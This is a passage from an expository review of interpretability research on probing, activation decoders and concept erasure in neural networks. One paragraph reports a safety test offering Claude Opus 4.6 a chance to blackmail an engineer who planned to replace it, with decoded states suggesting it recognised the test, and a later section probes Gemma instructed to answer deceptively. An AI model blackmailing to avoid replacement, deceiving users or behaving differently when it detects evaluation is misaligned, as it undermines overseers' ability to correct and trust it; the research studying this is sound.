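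Even a decoder that uses the states may mix information from them with what it would have guessed without them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce this by changing the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its states. The resulting decoder was less vague and made up fewer details, though it still made them up frequently. Sampling several answers also helps. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but these were under a fifth of all cases. Agreement is a useful sign of reliability here because the secret words are arbitrary, but samples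 could agree just as consistently on something the decoder learned in its own training.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate the two sources of an answer instead. Their decoder turns a state into text before anyone asks a question, and a second model then answers from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the text lacked the information. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method answered up to 62 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 49 per cent for the best decoder that answered directly. Because the method is designed to reconstruct the input, a form of text inversion, it can show how much of the input survives in a state but not what the target model has added.

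Anthropic's approach also checks the description itself, since a plausible description may contain little information about the state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. The first model is rewarded for descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the states, so the descriptions must carry a good deal of information about them.

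The reward applies to the whole description, however, so a false claim can survive among true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, and they call the second model a weak check on any single claim. Descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention, which is the kind of detail a language model would supply from its own knowledge of the subject. The technical paper advises reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. This is more cautious than the subtitle of Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which is "Turning Claude's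 thoughts into text".

Those error rates concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the target model has inferred are harder to verify. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It didn't blackmail the engineer or mention that the situation might be a test, but the decoder's descriptions of its states included the claim that the scenario was constructed. The decoder might have recovered the story from the states and inferred this itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic, but both comparisons change the text and so would also affect the decoder's own judgement. They also altered the model's awareness of being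 tested by adding a vector to its states, and the descriptions again changed as predicted. This is the best evidence of the three that the decoder was responding to the model's state and not just to the story, because the prompt stayed the same.

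## Does ease of decoding sort the clear cases correctly?

A test for representation should give a low score when a network has learned nothing about a property and a high score when the network clearly stores it. Ease of decoding produces both false positives and false negatives. Networks with random weights are a good check for false positives. Researchers can check for false negatives in a few small or well-studied networks where they know roughly how a property is stored.

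### Random layers on trained word vectors

Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that had random matrices in place of all the weights above the word vectors. These are their results for part of speech, with code lengths in kilobits. The dataset has about two million labels, so the codes are longer than in their experiment with random tags.

| States | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
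|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 91.3 | 483 | 462 |
| Random layer 1 | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |
| Random layer 2 | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |
| Trained layer 1 | 97.8 | 209 | 192 |
| Trained layer 2 | 97.5 | 252 | 216 |

The trained layers have the shortest codes, as they should, but the random layers' codes are much closer in length to theirs than to the word vectors'. On the variational code, a random layer's code is 210 kilobits shorter than the word vectors', which is 77 per cent of the reduction achieved by trained layer 1. Any cutoff between 273 and 483 kilobits would count the random layers as representing part of speech and the word vectors as not representing it, although of the two only the word vectors are a product of training. The random layers do well because they mix neighbouring words into each state, which lets a probe tell "the love" from "they love".

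The random version of ELMo keeps the trained word vectors, so comparing it with the trained version shows only what training the upper layers adds. At layer 2, training shortens the variational code by 21 kilobits and the online code by 78. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two codes give opposite results at layer 2. The variational code is shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code is shorter with trained ones (55 against 65). Comparing a network with a random copy is better than using a fixed cutoff, but the result can still depend on the compression method.

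### Why random features are often enough

Restricting the probe to linear functions does not solve the problem, because almost any smooth property is linearly decodable from a wide enough random network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this using a classical result.

Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a unit with random weights $\omega$ on input $x$. Suppose the property $z$ is a weighted average over all the units that one could draw, where $\beta(\omega)$ is the weight for each:

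$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

A network with $d$ random units contains a sample of them, and a linear probe can compute the sample's average:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

The probe then works like an opinion poll, in that its accuracy depends on how many random units it samples. With $d$ units, its expected squared error is at most $K^2B^2/d$, where $K$ is the largest output any unit can have and $B^2$ is the average of $\beta(\omega)^2$. If $K = 1$ and $B = 2$, for example, 400 units give an expected squared error of at most 0.01. $B$ is small for properties that change smoothly with the input and can be very large for properties that change abruptly. The argument does not assume that the network has learned anything.

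Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation to see how wide a network has to be in practice. Each input was a point in a square, and the properties were its two coordinates. A fixed random transformation turned the point into 256 cosine waves, and a small non-linear network turned those into a state of up to 1,024 numbers. They measured *forward* $R^2$, the share of the coordinates' variance that a linear probe on the state explains. It reached about 1 in random networks only 100 units wide, the same as in networks trained to report the coordinates. Linear usable information would have been near its maximum in both kinds of network.

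### Predicting the state from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further diagnostics. *Reverse predictivity* swaps the two sides of the regression and measures how much of the state's variance the properties explain. If $r$ is the state and $z$ the list of properties,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - \mathbb{E}[r]\rVert^2}.$$

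Suppose a state has 100 coordinates with equal variance. Two of them hold two unrelated properties exactly, and the other 98 vary independently of those two. A linear probe recovers both properties perfectly, so forward $R^2$ is 1, but the properties explain only 2 per cent of the state's variance, so reverse $R^2$ is 0.02.

*Spectral concentration* measures what share of the variance the properties explain along the top principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. It uses as many components as there are properties and weights them equally. The last diagnostic, *transfer*, trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

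In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for a trained one. It rose to 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Reading a property from a direction with little variance takes a large weight, so the penalty pushes the properties into the directions with the most variance. The other two diagnostics distinguished random from trained networks less clearly when the networks were wide. Spectral concentration rose with width to 0.71 in random networks, compared with nearly 1 in trained ones. In the transfer test, probes trained on the middle of the square and tested further out did almost as well on wide random networks as on trained ones.

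Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. They drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and probed for the twelve numbers that give their positions. They drew each arrangement in two visual styles, underwater and Wild West. For the transfer test, they trained a probe on one style and measured how well its predictions correlated with the true positions in the other.

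| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The random network's forward score depends heavily on how the probe is fitted. It rose from 0.33 to 0.66 with a better-chosen penalty on the probe's weights, which would have made the trained model's advantage look much smaller. Even so, a state of 768 numbers was not wide enough for the random network to match the trained one. The transfer results are good evidence that DINOv3 has learned something about position, because the gap between the trained and random networks was as large across styles as within one. But only the directions carried over well. Without recalibration, $R^2$ in the new style fell as low as −58.8.

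A reverse $R^2$ of 0.18 looks low, but 1 was never attainable. Twelve properties can explain at most the variance in the state's twelve leading principal components. In general, if $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component and the properties have $k$ independent dimensions,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

For the underwater scenes, this ceiling was 0.61. DINOv3 reached 35 per cent of it and the random network reached 5 per cent. On photographs of faces, where the properties were labelled attributes, two trained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceilings, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for random networks.

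On two standard sets of computer-generated or laboratory images, however, the trained models were easier to decode than random ones but had lower reverse $R^2$. The random networks' states varied in only a few directions on these images, so a few properties could explain much of their variance. Larger versions of DINOv3 also had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores than smaller ones. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that it is useful for a general-purpose model to represent much more than any one list of properties covers.

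That is also the main reason not to treat reverse predictivity as a test for representation. The hand-built network in the first section stores grammatical number in one component. If its state has a thousand independent components of equal variance, number explains a thousandth of the total. Dividing by the ceiling, which is also a thousandth, corrects the score to 1. But if one unrelated component had ten times the variance of the others, the corrected score would fall to a tenth, even though the network would use number exactly as before.

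Reverse predictivity also changes under recodings that leave the network's outputs the same. In the example with 100 coordinates, dividing the 98 unrelated ones by 100 and multiplying the weights that read them by 100 would raise reverse $R^2$ from 0.02 to 0.995. Kutluozen and colleagues found that standardising each dimension barely changed their result for DINOv3, so the scale of individual dimensions does not explain that result. They describe their diagnostics as necessary conditions for the strong claim that the chosen properties account for most of the variation in the state. A low score refutes that claim, but the network may still represent the properties in some weaker sense.

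### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known apparent false negative comes from Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02 per cent.

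They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The trained network hardly represents the board if judged by the linear probe. The non-linear probe seems to recover the board almost perfectly from the trained network but fails on the random one. If it were reconstructing the board from the list of moves, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggested it might, it should also have succeeded on the random network, which generally preserves the moves too. This doesn't settle the matter, because the moves might be harder to extract from random states, but in this case the larger decoder class added almost no false positives.

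Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", a linear probe's accuracy on the same network rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

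The two descriptions differ by an XOR. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move, and let $p$ be 1 if White is to move. Then

$$\text{black} = m \ \text{XOR}\ p.$$

If the state stores $m$ and $p$ in separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot combine them into a colour, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between $m$ and colour, so the two convey the same information about the board, but the state has far more linear usable information about $m$. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns should read colour easily, because "mine" then means "black".

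An untrained network should fail on the new labels too. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was 34 to 37 per cent accurate. But always guessing the most common label for each square and move is 62 per cent accurate, so that probe was probably badly fitted. Garg's floor of 81 per cent is a better comparison. Even a high score on the right labels may not be enough, because *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the board linearly decodable in a one-layer model that did not use it to choose moves.

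The choice of labels can therefore matter as much as the choice of decoder. The risk is that a researcher who may relabel freely can make almost anything linearly decodable. In the extreme case, the researcher could define the label as whatever a complicated probe outputs, which would only move the complexity from the decoder into the property. The labels "mine" and "yours" do not raise this concern, because they are as simple as "black" and "white" and they suit the network's task. The rules for a legal move are the same for both players once one knows whose discs are whose. Nanda and colleagues also found components of the network that collect information only from the current player's earlier moves, or only from the opponent's.

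They doubt that there is always a fact about which description is natural. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a unit whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Newton's law uses the square, which favours the second description. A linear probe for distance might not reveal the difference, because if distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear regression of distance on its square still has an $R^2$ of 0.94.

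In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) similarly argue from the wider literature that the hypothesis is testable only once a researcher has specified the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the feature. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of internal states. Its strong version holds that they represent all features this way. By the end of 2025, 612 papers had used the term, 447 of them from that year.

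### More features than dimensions

Linear probes can fail even when every feature has its own direction. If a network has more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. It works as long as only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart. Their strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ lie between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect when $z_1$ is above 0.5, on inputs that combine feature 1 with feature 2, or feature 2 with feature 3. The probe has to respond to the first direction and ignore the second. But the three directions cancel out when added together, so any linear score with the value 1 on the first and 0 on the second must have the value −1 on the third:

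$$\text{score} = z_1 - z_3$$

This probe classifies every training input correctly because features 1 and 3 never occur together there. When they do occur together, with all strengths equally likely, it misses three quarters of the cases in which $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent. A non-linear decoder can avoid these errors by first identifying which two features are active, since each pair occupies its own third of the plane.

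In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on simulated states with up to 10,000 features. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches for the few features that best explain each state. With up to 500 features, sparse coding was right in 92 per cent of cases on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for linear probes. With more features, sparse coding fell behind because it could no longer learn the right directions from the data. When given the true directions, it scored about 97 per cent regardless of the number of features.

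They also estimate that, with a million features of which 100 are active at a time, non-linear recovery would need a state of about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. The formulas leave out unknown constants, so these figures show how the requirements grow rather than the exact limits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the linear bound applies to a single linear map that must recover every feature, within a fixed error, on every allowed combination of features. Probing for one property on typical text is much easier.

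On a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding did only slightly better than linear probes, averaging 95.8 per cent against 95.6 across eight text-classification tasks. Those tests did not hold out any combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. Superposition could therefore cause serious false negatives, but the evidence so far comes from simulations.

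### Features stored by size

Ease of decoding fails more clearly as a test in some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and update a single state at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. Those with a state of only 64 numbers repeated 97 per cent of sequences without a mistake, so the final state must contain the tokens in a form the network can use.

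These small networks encode a token's position in the size of its vector instead of the direction. They add each token's vector to the state at a smaller scale than the one before, much as the number 352 stores three digits at different magnitudes. No linear function returns the middle digit of every three-digit number. To find the 5 in 352, one has to identify the 3, subtract 300 and then look at what is left. Similarly, the network outputs the token stored at the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, removes it from the state and moves on to the next token. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*.

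| Decoder | Accuracy, state of 64 | Accuracy, state of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 99 |
| Hidden layer | 4 | 100 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 25 | 100 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Built to peel off one token at a time | 97 | 100 |

For the small networks, adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helps. A recurrent decoder does far better when it receives each decoded token as input. Decoding depends on the decoder having the right form, and the standard options, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer, would have missed the tokens altogether. Csordás and colleagues confirmed their account by editing single tokens in the state, which changed the output as predicted in 87 per cent of cases.

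This is a false negative, but a narrow one, because the large networks stored the same tokens linearly and onion representations suit only sequences that a network reads out in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might also use onion representations, since these models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they have not tested this.

### Days on a circle

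Circular features, which researchers often cite as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, are less of a problem for probes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week are arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper calls this feature non-linear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension. The circle lies in a plane, and a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear classifier can identify the day.

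Different labels can again hide this. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and the researcher numbers them from 1 to 7. Linear regression from the circle to the day's number has an $R^2$ of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Reverse $R^2$ is 0.33, even if the state contains nothing but the day. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that their diagnostics give low scores to features that lie on curves, but in this case a separate yes-or-no label for each day would raise reverse $R^2$ to 1.

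Engels and colleagues also argued that the circle represents time continuously, so that early Tuesday would lie slightly towards Monday. If so, a classifier for seven days would miss some of what the circle represents. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The representations of weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days either. The model encoded the time of day almost entirely in a separate direction. The seven names therefore seem to be the right labels, and a researcher who fitted a smooth curve through the days would have attributed meanings to states that the model hardly ever produces.

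### What a stricter decoder class changes

A small decoder class stops the probe from doing computation that the network should have done. A linear probe can't compute an XOR or the rules of Othello, so it can't make a network appear to have computed them. But it can memorise common words, and it can read smooth properties from a wide random network. Stricter probes also miss tokens that a network encodes by magnitude, and they can fail on new combinations of superposed features. By contrast, better labels correct the errors with black and white discs and with numbered weekdays, without any change to the decoder.

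A stricter class of decoders also does not always make it easier to tell a trained network from a random one. For the colours in Othello-GPT, the gap in decoding accuracy between the two was about 6 percentage points with a linear probe and 24 with a probe that had a hidden layer. A decoder that ignores the state does equally well on both networks, and so does an unrestricted decoder if every input produces a distinct state. The gap must therefore be largest somewhere between these extremes, at a point that can differ for each property and network.

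## Do networks use the information that is easiest to decode?

A probe shows what information an outside observer could recover from a state, but the network's later layers may not use that information. Suppose the hand-built network from the first section, which stores whether the subject is plural, also stored whether the sentence is a question, in a component that no later layer reads. A linear probe would decode both properties perfectly, but only the first could affect the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information in networks' states, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

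Researchers test whether a network uses a property by changing its state and watching the output. They can remove the information about the property and see whether the network does worse at its task. They can also replace the property's value with another and see whether the output changes to match, as Csordás and colleagues did when they edited single tokens in an onion representation.

### Removing what a probe finds

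Networks encode properties that their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander and colleagues, compared networks whose task depended on a property with networks whose task did not. The properties were tense and the grammatical number of the subject and object. Pretrained word vectors could have carried this information into both kinds of network, so the researchers also trained the vectors from scratch. Probes still decoded the properties about equally well from both. A network that keeps "walk" and "walked" apart for any reason will also preserve tense, which makes this result less surprising. But a network may use a property that it doesn't need, so only an intervention can show whether it does.

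In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues carried out such an intervention on BERT, using *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the states, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

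These are their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and before any deletion it predicted the word correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right: property deleted | Words right: random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
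| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used. A probe finds them far more often than guessing would, but deleting them doesn't make BERT's predictions worse. They may be left over from earlier processing, because BERT did somewhat worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and deleted phrase boundaries from a middle layer instead.

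Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, with a rank correlation of only 0.085. Six properties are too few to establish this, and raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparison, since a probe that never recognised a name would still score 86 per cent on named entities. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the damage to word prediction is 0.77. That figure is no more reliable, because the damage also depends on how many directions they deleted to remove each property. For grammatical relations they deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional states, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

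Comparing the same property across layers avoids part of this problem. When the word was visible, coarse part of speech could be decoded with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but deleting it did by far the most harm at layer 11, where word prediction fell by 41 points.

### Erasing the linear trace exactly

A less destructive method follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every label, in which case linear usable information is zero.

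The proof is short when there are two labels. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average states for the two labels, $\mu$ the average of all states, and $w \cdot r + k$ the probe's score for a state $r$. Log loss $\ell$ curves upwards as a function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot R + k,\ T)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot \mu_T + k,\ T)\big].$$

If $\mu_0 = \mu_1$, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every state the same score, which is a constant guess. Conversely, start from the best constant guess, which sets $w$ to zero and gives label 1 its overall frequency $p$. The slope of the average loss with respect to $w$, in nats, is

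$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - T)\,R\big] = p\,(\mu - \mu_1).$$

Unless the averages coincide, this slope is not zero, and a small change in the weights makes the probe better than the constant guess.

In the XOR example from the second section, the average state is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for both labels, so the linear usable information was zero. The theorem covers log loss and other convex losses but not accuracy, which could still be above chance in that example.

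LEACE, which stands for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

$$r' = r - W^{+} P\, W (r - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the rescaled states vary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the states removes the linear information about the property. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's states, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some linear information.

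*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments with both methods. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly after deletion. With nothing deleted, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

| Property | INLP: property / random | LEACE: property / random |
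|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. With LEACE, random deletion did almost no harm, and every targeted deletion clearly hurt performance. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original experiment suggested. The drop in performance from deleting grammatical relations was 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

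Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, so that later layers could not make the erased information linearly decodable again. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, erasing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

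The size of the effect is harder to trust. For another model, Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, which is higher than the 2.66 bits from predicting words by their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have used word frequencies, so some of the damage must have another cause. The erasure may produce combinations of activity that later layers never received in training.

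### What an unchanged output can mean

A network may still use a property even if erasing the property's linear trace leaves the output unchanged. In the XOR example, LEACE changes nothing because the two average states are already equal. But a later layer could still compute XOR and the network could give it as its answer, so the output would depend entirely on a property whose erasure had no effect. Belrose and colleagues therefore say that erasure prevents use only if the decoder class is expressive enough relative to the network.

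Later layers can also restore information that an experimenter has deleted. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on the layers above fell by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it from a higher layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. An unchanged output after an early deletion may therefore mean only that the network recomputed the property.

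Correlated properties cause a further difficulty, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved is unavoidable. Let $T$ be the erased property and $U$ another property correlated with it, both with values 0 and 1. Suppose that within each group of inputs with the same $U$, the average state no longer depends on $T$. Call these group averages $m_0$ and $m_1$, and let $\pi_t$ be the probability that $U = 1$ when $T = t$. The average states for the two values of $T$ then differ by

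$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The correlation makes the first factor non-zero, and LEACE makes the whole product zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$. A linear probe could then no longer decode $U$ either. If $U$ is still linearly decodable after the erasure, then $T$ must be linearly decodable within at least one of the groups.

In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Having a chest tube correlates strongly with a collapsed lung diagnosis. After the erasure, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A network whose later layers treat patients with and without a collapsed lung diagnosis differently could still use that information.

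Removing every linear and nonlinear trace of a property is not a realistic alternative. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can do this in general without damaging the rest of the state, because the information could be present in encrypted form. A state that identifies the sentence also determines its syntax, so erasing syntax completely would require merging the states of different sentences. Erasure experiments therefore depend on a choice of decoder class, just as probes do.

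A changed output is better evidence that the network uses the property, but the deletion may also have removed something correlated with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered completely for coarse part of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

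### Interventions on newer models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. The team then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each state as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 16,384.

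They ranked these features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then deleted several sets of 16 features and recorded how many answers flipped and how much the probe's score changed relative to its original value.

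| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest effect on the answer, by sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe affected its score more than the features high in both rankings did, but they flipped only half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a probe's weights does not identify the features a model uses. But alignment ignores how active a feature is, and a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little to what the probe detects.

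Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the first row using only the probe and the features' activity, with no information about the model's answers, yet deleting them flipped more answers than deleting any other set. Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 per cent. In this experiment, then, the information that the probe decodes does influence behaviour, and the paper's title is stronger than its results support. The deletions also did not make the model honest. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

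Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, propose three grades of evidence. A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it on inputs like those in its training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe stays correct when someone changes the parts of the input that determine the property. It is *steerable* if pushing the state along the probe's direction makes the network act as if the property had changed. To move the probe's estimate from $t$ to $t'$, they add a multiple of its weight vector $w$ to the state:

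$$r' = r + \frac{t' - t}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They applied these definitions to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. A probe on the first layer of the language component predicted the share of the task's time remaining with an $R^2$ of 0.95, so this property was weakly decodable. But the probe's prediction hardly changed when the instruction named a different fruit from the one the robot was reaching for, so the probe probably did not use the instruction.

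Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a second probe, on layer 10, and included examples of swapped instructions that they had labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the swap, though its $R^2$ on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but the probe had been trained on the same kind of change that was meant to test it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the model by pushing the first layer's state towards a point 20 per cent further through the task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those that belonged at the later point. This is weak evidence that the model does not use information about progress, because they tried only one direction, taken from the probe that ignored instructions, at one strength. The camera also still showed the arm in its earlier position, so even a model that used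 progress might not have produced the later movement.

The paper's appendix shows more clearly that a network can leave decodable information unused. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten trials. The layer-10 probe could distinguish the two instructions, so the information had reached that layer, but it did not affect which fruit the robot chose.

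Language models can also fail to express relations that a probe decodes easily. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) engineering sketches written as shapes and coordinates. A linear probe had to classify the relation between two shapes as one of eight types, such as parallel, tangent or unconstrained. Each model also had to name the relation by completing a line of text. The scores are macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses and weights all eight types equally. Uniform guessing gives about 0.125.

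| | Lowest of eight models | Highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, random weights | 0.475 | 0.546 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.678 | 0.720 |
| Model's own answer | 0.028 | 0.344 |

The probe did better on the trained models than on models with random weights, which shows that training had made the relations easier to decode. Yet the models' own answers were far worse than the probe's, partly because the models were biased towards particular words. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "Coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for this bias raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probe's.

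Liang and colleagues tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the average difference between the two kinds of state. At the greatest strength, this switched at most 7 per cent of answers to "parallel", no more than random directions did. They also disrupted one shape in the input, then restored its original state at a later layer, which often restored the probe's prediction. But they measured the probe's output rather than the model's, so this does not show that the model uses the relation.

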